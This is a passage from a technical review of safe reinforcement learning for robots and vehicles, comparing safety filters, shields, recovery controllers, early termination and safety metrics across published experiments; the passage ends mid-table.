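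The demanding assumption is that the filter is perfect, which requires knowing exactly where the safe set ends. The safe set may also be empty, because safety has to hold whatever chance does. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, for example, a drone is never certain to avoid the wall, so no state is safe. Engineers usually avoid this problem by assuming a maximum gust strength, which then determines how strict the filter is.

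### Zero violations with the Car robot

Oh and colleagues tested their recipe with the Car robot on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Goal and Circle. Their version of Goal suits a filter well because the goal, the four pillars and the square wall around them all stay in fixed positions. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall is a violation. In Circle, the only violation is crossing the wall around the track.

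Exact methods for computing the safe set stop working beyond about six continuous variables, and the car has at least 40 sensor readings. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a fallback policy only to avoid failure, along with a neural network that estimates how safe a state is. They built two filters from these. The value-based filter overrides the agent when the network's estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter uses a copy of the simulator instead of the network. Before each step, it simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and it accepts the action if the simulated car almost stops without a violation. A stopped car can stay stopped, so the fallback policy can keep the car safe after any accepted action.

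The task policy trained with SAC for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five runs of each method. The baselines were CPO and plain SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation. With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in any run on either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations because its network makes mistakes, but fewer than SAC or CPO.

Neither filter lowered the final return. On Goal, both filtered agents did about as well as plain SAC. CPO was far behind after 100,000 steps and matched the others only after training to convergence. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and got a clearly higher return than every other method, including CPO after its extra training. Oh and colleagues think this is because the reward encourages the car to go faster near a wall. An unfiltered agent therefore spends much of its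 early experience hitting the wall, and the filter replaces those episodes with useful driving. On Goal, the direct path often misses the pillars anyway, so the filter has less to remove.

The comparison with CPO is less informative than the comparison with plain SAC. SAC, unlike CPO, reuses old experience, and 100,000 steps is 1% of the training that Ray and colleagues gave their Car robots. Plain SAC uses the same learning algorithm as the filtered agents, and the comparison with it supports the theorem.

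The count of zero violations also covers only task training. The fallback policy needed 2 million steps of its own, 20 times as many as the Goal task. Those steps presumably included many violations in the simulator, because a network learns where crashes happen largely by crashing. Oh and colleagues can reply that one filter serves any number of tasks in the same arena, because it depends only on the robot and the failures. But the rollout-based filter also needs an accurate simulator at every step and a known way to stop safely, which a car has but a drone in flight or a robot in mid-stride may not.

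### Filters that block too much

The rollout-based filter was safe but probably not perfect. It rejects any action after which its fallback policy can't stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better policy could. With a small change, the theorem's proof still applies to a filter that allows only some of the safe actions and replaces any other action with one of those. The maximum in the second equation then runs over the allowed actions, and the agent learns the best policy that the filter permits.

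The filter causes this loss of return, and no amount of training can recover it. In the two-route example, if the filter's margin around every hazard were so wide that the shortest permitted route took 20 steps, even a perfectly trained agent would reach 50 goals instead of 71.4.

Feng and colleagues show how easily a filter becomes this strict. Their train runs on tracks with an unknown slope, and in one task a downhill stretch can reduce braking by up to 3 m/s², leaving an effective rate of only 1 m/s². A filter that must keep the train safe on every possible track has to assume this worst case everywhere. At 30 m/s, it lets the train accelerate only with 718 metres to spare, compared with 176.5 metres for a filter that knows the track is level.

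One proposed shield for trains learns about the track as the train runs. The train takes noisy measurements of the slope at its current position. Since the slope can change only so much per metre, each measurement also limits what the slope can be nearby, and averaging many measurements gives a tighter limit. The shield uses the tightest limit it has, so it becomes less strict as measurements come in. A human expert writes the shield's rules and proves them safe with a theorem prover. The proof assumes that the model of the train is right.

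Because of noise, a limit based on measurements can be wrong. The designer therefore sets a safety budget, which is the total probability of error allowed for the shield and is separate from the cost budget $d$. With a safety budget of 0.001, the probability of ever leaving the safe states is at most 0.001. Feng and colleagues used that budget for the whole of training in the first task below, and 10⁻⁷ per episode in the others. They compared three SAC agents, with three runs each: one without a shield, one with a shield that always assumes the worst, and one with the adaptive shield.

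| Task | No shield: return (training crashes) | Worst-case shield: return | Adaptive shield: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, one hilly track | 8.3 (111) | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, varied tracks, good sensor | 10.0 (103) | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 (94) | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 (326) | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 (987) | 4.5 | 6.6 |

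Neither shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The worst-case shield reduced return by between a third and two fifths on the train and aircraft tasks, and the adaptive shield recovered most of that loss. The most extreme case is the river task, where the robot has to find a bridge at an unknown position. A shield that never learns where the bridge is must stop the robot from ever crossing. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and walk along the bank until it saw the bridge.

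A sharper probability bound alone can make a shield less strict. On the hilly track, Feng and colleagues also ran the adaptive shield with Chebyshev's inequality, a very general bound on how far an average can stray, in place of the sharper Hoeffding inequality. The return dropped from 7.0 to 5.4, no better than with the worst-case shield. An experimenter who saw only the Chebyshev result would have concluded that safety lowers return on this track.

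They also varied the safety budget. Two tasks responded strongly:

| Safety budget per episode | Train, noisy sensor: return (training crashes) | Aircraft: return |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10.2 (124) | 10.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.4 (0.3) | 8.9 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 (0) | 8.4 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 (0) | 6.6 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 (0) | 6.0 |

On the other three tasks, return barely changed. The aircraft had no crashes at any budget, so the stricter settings lowered its return by 4 points with no visible safety benefit in three runs. That isn't enough evidence to loosen every shield, because on the noisy train a budget of 0.1 led to more training crashes than using no shield. This is consistent with the guarantee, since the shield could fail in one out of ten episodes and training lasted at least 4,000 episodes.

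The aircraft with the loosest shield also earned a higher return than the one without a shield, 10.1 against 6.7, so the unshielded agent must have been well below the best return it could have reached. That agent still crashed about 25 times in 10,000 test steps.

Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, worked on a mobile robot that drives to one goal after another among random obstacles. The classic shield for such a robot is a model predictive controller. It plans a short sequence of movements that stays a fixed distance from the nearest obstacles and whose first move is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. The robot makes that first move, and the controller plans again. Because the controller plans only a short way ahead, a robot in the corner of an L-shaped wall may sit still, as that can be the safe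 move closest to "drive towards the goal".

Their version turns the fixed distance into a penalty for being near obstacles, and a second SAC agent, the supervisor, adjusts the penalty weights as the robot moves. The supervisor pays a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck. At every other step its reward is

$$-\,d_{\min}\,\lVert a_{\text{task}} - a_{\text{shield}} \rVert^2$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle. Overruling the task agent two metres from an obstacle thus costs four times as much as the same correction at half a metre. The supervisor learns to leave the task agent alone in the open and to step in near walls.

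Dawood and colleagues trained for a million steps in three arenas of increasing difficulty, with three runs each. In the two harder arenas, the classic shield had no collisions but reached the fewest goals of any method. The dynamic shield reached more goals than the classic one and had almost no collisions, while some of the unshielded methods had up to 200. Unconstrained SAC still reached the most goals. Part of the dynamic shield's improvement came from turning the fixed distance into a penalty, which meant the controller no longer guaranteed that the robot would avoid obstacles.

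### Agents that keep running into the filter

An agent trained without a filter has not learned what the filter will do. If the short-route agent from the two-route example is run with a filter that blocks hazards, it drives to the edge of the first hazard, is stopped, and tries again. It could spend the whole episode there and reach no goals. Oh and colleagues mention earlier studies in which agents unaware of a filter kept triggering it and ended up oscillating. They largely avoid this by keeping the filter in place throughout training, so that an agent that loses time at the edge gets a lower return and learns to go round.

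Even then, the agent in the theorem's setting has no incentive to avoid proposing blocked actions, because the reward depends only on the action the robot carries out. If proposing to brake and proposing to accelerate both end in braking, they earn the same reward. A car could therefore rely on emergency braking without losing return, though a passenger might object.

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways to reduce a safety shield's interventions on the Goal and Button tasks of Safety Gym. The shield checks that the robot can always come to a full stop without touching anything. It calculates every place the robot and the obstacles could be before the robot stops, and if these areas overlap, the robot carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. The lidar can't detect an obstacle hidden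 behind another one, and a shield that allowed for hidden obstacles would have been stricter, so they gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle, while the agent relied on the lidar.

The obvious remedy, a fixed penalty for each intervention, worked badly. On Button, a penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided the shield above all else and its return collapsed. The theorem also no longer applies, because the penalized agent maximizes something other than the task reward.

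The other methods act before the shield has to intervene. Proactive replacement tests the agent's action over the whole of the next decision step and, if it would trigger the shield, draws random actions until one passes. Proactive projection searches for the point nearest to the agent's target that the robot can reach safely, and sends the robot there. Thumm and colleagues also trained a shielded agent with a PID multiplier, counting each shield intervention as a cost.

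Over ten runs of 2 million steps, the shielded agents had no collisions. They did press wrong buttons, which the shield did not cover because a button can become wrong while a stopped robot is touching it. Projection greatly reduced the shield's interventions. It got slightly less return than the plain shield but more than the agent with the multiplier. Replacement reduced interventions less, because its random draws often included no action that passed the shield's check. In a second experiment, in which a robot arm worked next to a moving person, the plain shield intervened on 2.5% of steps, and projection and replacement both reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement lost no performance and projection lost a little. The agent with the multiplier never learned a good policy, even after extensive tuning.

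Projection reduced return slightly in both settings, which is roughly what would be expected from the argument about strict filters. Projection rules out in advance any step that would have triggered the shield halfway through, even though such a step is not necessarily bad.

### Overrides in the training data

An override can also damage learning by corrupting the training data. PPO makes well-rewarded actions more likely, but its updates are valid only if the policy chose those actions. Suppose a walking robot stumbles, a recovery controller takes over and steadies it, and the robot then walks on and earns a high return. A standard implementation that records the robot's executed actions will treat the controller's actions as the policy's own and make them more likely. Because the controller is designed to make the robot stand still, these updates shift the policy slightly from walking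 towards standing.

Oh and colleagues avoid this by recording the agent's proposed action with the outcome that followed, which is accurate data about the filtered environment. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) deals with a controller that takes over for many steps in a row whenever the robot leaves a safe region around its normal upright pose. The usual correction for data from another policy is importance sampling, which reweights each action by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. It fails here because many recovery controllers are deterministic, so they have no probability density to divide by.

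The solution is to drop the controller's steps from the update while keeping their effect on return. Let $R$ be the safe region, θ the policy's parameters and $r(\tau)$ the return of the whole episode τ, recovery included. The gradient of the average return is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\left(\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[s_t \in R]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right]$$

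where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[s_t \in R]$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. To see why, write the probability of an episode as a product with one factor for each choice of action and each response of the environment. Changing θ changes only the factors in which the policy chose. The controller's factors stay fixed, so they vanish from the derivative, and nobody has to know what they are.

This leaves the agent with little information about the edge of the region, and SafeExplorer adds two things there. First, it directly calculates the value of a state in which the controller takes over. The agent earns nothing during recovery, so if the controller needs $k$ steps to bring it back, that value is $\gamma^k$ times the value of the state where it returns. With γ = 0.99, a 50-step recovery loses about 40% of the value. Second, it gives the agent a small reward for imitating the controller,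 but only for recoveries that succeeded.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking robots with ten runs each. The safe region started small and grew during training, so this filter also became less strict over time. They compared the method with PPO, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which use no recovery controller, and with an adapted version of the earlier Recovery RL. The adapted version uses the same controller as SafeExplorer but attributes outcomes to the actions the policy proposed.

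| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| Recovery RL (adapted) | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

SafeExplorer fell 255, 43 and 21 times less than PPO during training on the three robots. Its reward matched PPO's on HalfCheetah and was higher on the other two. The constrained methods were as safe as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, which is an easy task, but their reward was about 2,750, compared with SafeExplorer's 3,855. On Go1, a model of a real four-legged robot, CPO fell more often than PPO.

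It is less clear that the biased gradient was the main problem. Daneshmand and colleagues also trained a version that kept the bias and left out the two additions. It earned at least as much reward as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Go1, though with 11 and 3.4 times as many falls. Correcting the gradient alone produced the lowest reward of any version on HalfCheetah, 1,982. The gains came when the additions were included too, and on Ant, imitating successful recoveries added 2,524 points of reward by itself. The correction makes the method theoretically sound, but the experiments don't show that it helps much without the additions.

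Ant is the most interesting of the three robots because its recovery controller is poor, and 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall. The adapted Recovery RL agent kept returning to states from which the controller could not save it, and it never learned to walk. SafeExplorer's agent learned to avoid those states. With the controller switched off after training, it still earned a return of 3,124 and fell 90 times in the test, compared with 939 times for PPO. On Go1, the policy still depended somewhat on the controller, which was active on about 5% of steps at the end of training. Daneshmand and colleagues intend to keep the controller on at deployment.

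All of these figures exclude the falls from training the recovery controller. Daneshmand and colleagues trained theirs in simulation, and when they add those falls to a single run's total, the reduction in falls shrinks from 255 to 21.3 times on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2.0 on Ant and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1. The Ant controller fell roughly 18,000 times in training, about 20 times as often as the walking policy it protected fell in its own training. Reusing the controller for further tasks spreads those falls over more runs, and a team with a hand-built controller avoids them. With weak controllers on a two-legged robot, Walker2D, the agent fell about three times as often as plain PPO and failed to learn the task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore advise measuring, before any task training starts, how often a controller catches the robot.

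## What return is compared with, and whether a crash already costs the agent

Oh and colleagues conclude that a good enough safety filter "does not degrade asymptotic performance". The subset argument shows that a safety requirement often lowers the best return. Both can be true because they compare the safe agent with different baselines.

| Compared with | What it is | Two-route example |
|---|---|---|
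| Best policy free to crash | The highest return of any policy | 100 goals |
| Best safe policy | The highest return of any policy that meets the safety requirement | 71.4 goals with no hazards allowed, 73.2 with a budget of 25 |
| Trained unconstrained agent | Whatever one algorithm learned from reward alone | Anything up to 100 goals |

Write $F(\infty)$ for the best return with no limit on cost and $\pi_{\text{free}}$ for the trained unconstrained agent. Then

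$$F(0) \le F(25) \le F(\infty), \qquad J_r(\pi_{\text{free}}) \le F(\infty)$$

No inequality links $\pi_{\text{free}}$ to the best safe policy, so a safe agent can earn more than an unconstrained one without breaking any rule.

The filter theorem is about $F(0)$, and the subset argument is about the gap between $F(0)$ and $F(\infty)$, which the filter doesn't change. Oh and colleagues describe their task as a constrained problem with a budget of exactly zero, and ordinary reinforcement learning as the opposite extreme, with an infinite budget. In the extended version of their paper, they also prove that any policy outside the set their filter permits has some chance of failing, so the filter excludes no policy that is certain to be safe.

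Part of the disagreement is about what "attainable performance" means. Oh and colleagues call it a "longstanding misconception" that safety "inevitably limits the agent's attainable performance". For the two-route robot, this belief is true if attainable performance means 100 goals and false if it means 71.4. An engineer who would never deploy a robot that drives through hazards can reasonably use 71.4. Someone who wants to know why return dropped after a team added a filter to a reckless agent needs both figures.

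Most experiments compare return with that of the trained agent, because the other two reference values are unknown. The Safety Gym instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, recommend that researchers divide their returns by those of OpenAI's own PPO run, as Ray and colleagues did. This normalization can be very misleading. On the hardest version of Point Goal in *CRAX*, PPO earned a return of 25.7 at a cost of 192.7, while P3O earned 56.0 within the cost budget of 25. P3O's normalized return would be 2.2, which reflects PPO's low return more than how much return is lost to safety.

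### When a crash ends the episode

If entering a hazard ended the episode, the short route in the two-route example would earn nothing, because it crosses a hazard before it reaches the goal. The best policy allowed to crash would then take the long route and reach the same 71.4 goals as the best safe policy, so requiring safety would not lower return.

Ending the episode works like a penalty equal to the reward the agent could still have earned. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, built a general method on this. They call a constraint loose if the best policy free to crash already satisfies it, and tight if it doesn't. For a robot that has to walk as far as possible, "don't fall over" is a loose constraint. For a robot with lava between it and its target, "stay out of the lava" is a tight one. Their method ends the episode as soon as the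 agent exceeds its budget and adds a final reward $r_e$, which can be negative. If the environment has no randomness, the highest return in the new problem is

$$\max\Big\{\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_d} J_r(\pi), \;\; \max_{\pi \notin \Pi_d} \big(R_{\text{before}}(\pi) + r_e\big) \Big\}$$

where $R_{\text{before}}$ is the reward a policy collects before it breaks the limit. Lowering $r_e$ lowers only the second term, so for a low enough $r_e$ the best policy in the new problem is the best safe policy in the old one.

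The final reward $r_e$ matters because ending an episode can spare the agent further penalties. In one of the mazes, an episode has 32 steps, and the agent loses 0.1 points on each step until it reaches the target. If $r_e$ were zero, an agent that had not yet found the target would avoid losing about 3 points by stepping into the lava at once.

Choosing $r_e$ is harder when crashes happen by chance. Suppose that crossing a hazard in the two-route example is usually harmless but has a 1% chance of ending the episode before the robot reaches the goal. An agent that always takes the short route averages 62.8 goals, compared with 71.4 for the long route. An early crash loses hundreds of steps of driving, but a late one loses very few, so the best plan without a limit on crashes is to take the long route for the first 670 steps and then make 33 short trips. This plan averages 75.8 goals and crashes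 in 28% of episodes, even though crashing already reduces the agent's return.

On the last trip, with ten steps left, the agent has no time for the long route and has a 99% chance of a goal on the short one. To deter it from taking the short route, the penalty for a crash would have to exceed the reward for 99 goals. If the crash risk were 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed the reward for 999 goals.

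Rao and colleagues build a softer version of the same idea into the agent's predictions. Their agent learns one estimate of future return and another of how close it will come to failure, and the second caps the first. Once the cap applies, the safety estimate replaces the rest of the return, so the agent gains nothing from a more rewarding but riskier plan. The designer must scale the safety measure to the size of the returns, since a cap that is too low would make the agent ignore the task. The theoretical guarantee is again about the best safe policy, but here an adversary disturbs the robot throughout. The guarantee therefore covers the best return under the worst disturbances, which is no higher than the best safe return without disturbances.

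### Ending episodes also changes learning

Sun and colleagues tested early termination on the simulated walking robots Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. These tasks normally give a bonus for every step the robot stays up, totalling 1,000 over a full episode for Hopper and Walker and 5,000 for Humanoid. They removed the bonus during training to compare ending episodes at a fall with letting them continue. Both of their learning algorithms learned to move when a fall ended the episode, but neither did when the episode continued, presumably because a robot lying on the floor collects a lot of useless experience.

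In other tasks, termination hinders learning. An agent that starts in the middle of a maze surrounded by lava dies after a few random steps, so it sees only a small area around its starting point. Sun and colleagues gave the agent a memory of its recent steps, which helped it apply what it had learned to places it had not visited. Their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 cases on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one, compared with 4 and 0 for CPO and 3 and 1 for PPO-Lagrangian.

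On Safety Gym's Car Goal, with a cost budget of 50, an agent whose episodes ended at the first unsafe step had a lower cost and a higher return than one that could see how much of its budget it had left. The best return under a budget of zero can't be higher than the best return under a budget of 50, so ending episodes at the first unsafe step must have made the task easier to learn.

### The baseline in the filter experiments

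In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the filtered agents matched or beat an ordinary SAC agent, which they present as evidence that safety and performance are separate. But the SAC agent's episodes ended at its first violation, which, according to the extended paper, was as soon as the car came within 2 cm of a pillar or wall. Oh and colleagues say this encourages the agent to stay safe, because it loses all later reward after a violation.

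Crashing therefore lowered the SAC agent's return. Like the filtered agents, it was trained towards something close to the best safe policy, and the comparison shows that the filter is at least as good as ending the episode for learning such a policy. To measure how much return an agent gives up by being safe rather than reckless, the experiment would need another SAC agent whose episodes continue after a violation.

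Even that agent might not earn much more reward on these two tasks. The pillars in Goal are solid, so driving into one saves no time. In Circle, the track with the highest reward lies inside the wall, so being able to pass through the wall would gain the agent little. In the Circle task of *CRAX*, by contrast, part of the best track lies outside the boundary, and crossing the boundary adds to the cost but doesn't physically stop the agent.

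### A lane-changing agent that learned faster with a supervisor

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car on a 400-metre, two-lane road. Two other cars drove ahead of it. The front one drove at 5.56 m/s and the second had a target speed of 12.5 m/s, so the second might pull out into the other lane at any moment. The learning car had to get past without being hit.

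A safety supervisor checked each action by predicting whether the other driver would change lanes, using a model of how people weigh the risk of a collision against the annoyance of slowing down. It then projected the cars' positions 0.7 seconds ahead and replaced any action that would bring them too close. It also stored the rejected action in the agent's memory with a collision penalty, so the agent learned from unsafe actions it never carried out. A filter that only replaces unsafe actions does not give the agent this penalty.

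Over 1,500 training episodes, the supervised agent had no collisions, while an agent with the same learning algorithm but no supervisor crashed in 129 episodes (8.6%). The supervised agent also earned much more reward in the first 200 episodes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its episodes not being cut short. The two learning curves met around episode 800, after which the unsupervised agent's return kept fluctuating because it still crashed.

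This is expected when the reward already penalizes crashes heavily. A collision ended the episode and subtracted 2,000 points, as much as the agent earned in 200 steps at the ideal speed. The best policy for that reward almost certainly doesn't crash, so the supervisor ruled out only actions that the agent would eventually have learned to avoid. The reported return includes the penalty, so collisions in 8.6% of episodes lower the unsupervised agent's average return by 172 points.

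The supervisor also had an advantage because the simulated drivers made their decisions with the same model it used to predict them. Chen and colleagues had fitted that model to a single volunteer, and it matched 83% of the volunteer's choices. With real drivers, some of the supervisor's predictions would be wrong, so it would have to either allow some collisions or keep more distance, which would probably lower return.

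### Tasks in *CRAX* with large and small gaps

On the easiest version of Point Goal in *CRAX*, the gap in return between the unconstrained and constrained agents is small. Tomilin and colleagues report an average return of 36.6 for PPO, which is unconstrained, and 33.2 for CRPO, which is constrained, while the cost fell from 100.4 to 24.8. The gap was also small in the single episode in which the unconstrained agent reached 33 goals and the CRPO agent reached 31.

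In Point Circle, the same two algorithms are much further apart, and the gap widens as the boundary shrinks:

| Point Circle | PPO return (cost) | CRPO return (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 127.0 (45.0) | 114.5 (24.7) |
| Level 2 | 127.2 (98.8) | 88.4 (24.4) |
| Level 3 | 127.5 (99.4) | 67.4 (25.3) |

PPO's return hardly changes as the permitted area shrinks, because nothing stops it from circling outside the boundary, as it did throughout the illustrated level 3 episode. CRPO has to follow a tighter loop, which earns less per step. Its return was 10% lower than PPO's at level 1 and 47% lower at level 3. Poor training may explain some of that gap, but a gap that grows steadily as the permitted area shrinks is what the subset argument predicts.

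The cost budget doesn't bind on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway at level 1, where even PPO finished within it. According to Tomilin and colleagues, the constrained agents they tracked never exceeded it during training either. PPO also finished within the budget on Walker Pathway at level 2, earning 10,434 at a cost of 21.8, while the best constrained agent, P3O, earned 7,461. The budget can't explain any of that 28% loss, because PPO's policy met it.

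It is odd that constrained agents got lower returns than PPO on these tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero, so an agent that is always within budget should train exactly like PPO, yet on the easiest version of Humanoid Height its return was about half of PPO's. CRPO should also have ignored cost throughout, but on the easiest version of Walker Pathway its return was 1,147, compared with 8,262 for PPO.

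The way *CRAX* measures cost during training may explain this. The multiplier and penalty updates compare the cost per step with the budget divided by the full length of an episode, which for Humanoid Height is 25 / 1,000 = 0.025. A humanoid that falls after 400 steps with a total cost of 12 is well within its budget of 25. But its cost per step is 0.03, which is above the 0.025 limit, so the algorithm raises the penalty. Robots fall often early in training, when a penalty does the most harm to learning. Tomilin and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, and confirming it would require an experiment with the budget switched off.

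The claim that the budget doesn't bind describes only the agents that were trained. When Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC on reward alone, its cost exceeded the limit of 25 on the easiest version of Humanoid Height. The best policy that is free to crash may well exceed the limit too, and PPO may not have found it.

### Two questions to ask of a new result

To understand why a safer agent does or doesn't earn less, it helps to know whether the policy that maximizes reward alone would crash, and whether crashes lower the reported score.

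Whether the best policy for the reward would crash depends on whether an unsafe step ends the episode, whether the obstacle is solid, and how large any penalty is. If that policy wouldn't crash, a loss of return points to poor training or a filter that blocks too much. If it would crash, some loss is unavoidable, and a paper that reports none probably had a weak unconstrained agent.

In Safety Gym, driving through a hazard doesn't lower the return, so the return alone can't show which agent is better. A success rate does reflect crashes, because a robot that crashes on the way doesn't arrive, so safer agents often have higher success rates. *ClearNav* (2026) trained a drone with penalties for flying fast near obstacles and for flying sideways, where its single forward camera can't see. On 18 new courses with fixed obstacles, the drone had a success rate of 97.1%, compared with 90.3% for the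 baseline. It also had 65% fewer collisions and flew faster. Success and safety both improved, so the baseline can't have been close to the best policy, whether or not safety is counted.

*Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO with PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car that had to reach a target position among fixed obstacles. The cost was the car's speed whenever it was within half a metre of an obstacle.

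| Agent | Success | Collision | Neither | Average closest distance to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 96.25% | 3.75% | 0% | 0.61 m |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 94.5% | 3.5% | 2% | 0.67 m |

Angulo and colleagues conclude that the constraint made the car safer without sacrificing performance. A collision already counts as a failure here, so the policy with the highest success rate wouldn't crash, and a good safe agent should have lost nothing. This agent's success rate fell by 1.75 percentage points, while its collision rate fell by only 0.25 points. On a test set of 400 tasks, that would be seven fewer successes and one fewer collision. In the 2% of runs that ended in neither success nor a collision, the car stopped short. Angulo and colleagues count this as safe behaviour, which it is, but the car also failed to arrive.

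The constraint may be the reason, since it limits speed near obstacles rather than collisions. A car that has to pass through a narrow gap can avoid the constraint cost only by driving through slowly or staying out. Neither the success rate nor anything else in the table measures time. The constrained car was probably slower, since Angulo and colleagues describe the PPO car as trying to reach its target as soon as possible.

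## How safety and reward are measured and compared

Which method looks safer can depend on whether violations are counted during training or testing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on Safety Gym's Doggo Goal task and ended each episode at the first unsafe step. One method, WCSAC, is a Lagrangian method that penalizes the worst predicted outcomes instead of the average one. Its agent failed in 1.3% of test episodes, after 10,825 violations during training. The paper's own method, DEA-RRL, hands control to a separate recovery policy whenever an action looks too risky. Its agent failed in 4.8% of test episodes but had only 706 violations during training.

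Judged only on safety, the WCSAC agent would be the better choice for a company that trains in a simulator, but a company that trains on a real robot and pays for repairs would prefer the other agent.

### Measuring the finished agent and its training

Most benchmark tables give the finished policy's average cost per episode, which leaves out the costs from training. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of training steps. An agent that reached exactly its cost limit of 25 in every 1,000-step episode would have a cost rate of 0.025. They want the total to include costs from the agent's actual training steps, not only from separate test episodes.

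Tomilin and colleagues count only the cost above the budget. If $\pi_t$ is the policy after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, their cumulative violation is

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(J_c(\pi_t) - d,\; 0\big)\,dt$$

A value of 1 means that the excess over the budget, averaged over training, was as large as the budget itself.

Four invented training runs, all with 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, show how far these measures can disagree:

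| Cost per episode during training | Final average cost | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 10 throughout | 10 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Swings between 0 and 50, half the time at each | 0 or 50 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 100 for the first half, then 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 1.5 |

The last run tied for the best final agent but had the worst training record. The first and third runs have the same cost rate because that measure doesn't capture the undesirable swings in cost, a weakness Ray and colleagues acknowledge. Cumulative violation differs between those two runs but is the same for the first and second, even though the second had less than half as many unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues prefer to count all cost because equal amounts usually mean equal risk, whether above or below the budget. That seems right when each unsafe step does its own damage, but the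 excess matters more if the budget is a legal limit.

Both training measures also divide by the length of training, so early unsafe behavior counts for less in a longer run. An agent that takes 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million steps and none afterwards has a cost rate of 0.01 if training stops after 10 million steps and 0.001 if it stops after 100 million.

The fourth common measure is the share of episodes with no cost, which suits failures that are unacceptable even once. Kanwar and colleagues apply it only to the finished policy because they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

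### What *CRAX* recorded during training

Tomilin and colleagues also defined reward efficiency to measure how quickly agents learn. It is the area under the curve of return against training steps, divided by the product of training length and the best final return that any constrained method reached on the task. An agent whose return rises in a straight line from zero to that best value over the course of training scores 0.5, while one that reaches it almost immediately and stays there scores close to 1.

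They computed both training measures for four methods on the eight level 1 tasks, with ten runs each. P3O learned fastest, with an average reward efficiency of 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO with a PID multiplier. It beat both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. It also went over budget by the most on every task where any agents went over, except Point Circle.

Part of the reason may be that P3O's penalty grows slowly. Its weight starts at 0.01 and increases by 10% per update, so it takes about 49 updates to reach 1. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero but rises at each update by three times the excess cost per step. The multiplier could pass 1 in a single update if the agent breaks the speed limit on half its steps. An agent under a weak penalty has more time to learn the task, but it can also break the rules for longer. Tomilin and colleagues did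 not test this explanation.

During training on Humanoid Velocity, P3O's excess over the cost budget of 25 averaged more than 25, but its final agent was within budget, with a cost of 19.3. PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version also went over budget during training and ended within it. FOCOPS was the only one of the four that never went over, but it barely learned to move. Its final return was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian, so staying within budget is weak evidence that it can learn safely.

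The two Lagrangian methods have similar final scores on these tasks, but the PID version went over budget by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either did, as it was designed to do. For a robot that learns in the real world, that could matter more than the 0.03 difference in reward efficiency.

### Rare bad episodes

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. A policy with a cost of 24 in every episode has a higher average and no cost-free episodes, but it never exceeds 25. If a cost of 24 means scuffed paint and a cost of 100 means a broken robot, the owner should prefer the second policy.

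A Lagrange multiplier doesn't help here, because it responds only to the average. To measure the bad episodes directly, Tetteh and Fleming use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. With 100 test episodes sorted from lowest cost to highest, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}$$

This is 100 for the first policy and 24 for the second. They call a policy tail-safe if this number is within the budget.

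They trained standard constrained methods on Safety-Gymnasium with a budget of 25 and tested each finished policy for 100 episodes. The last column below comes from subtracting the worst tenth's share from the average, which leaves the average cost of the other 90% of episodes:

| Agent and task | Return | Average cost | Worst 10% | Other 90% |
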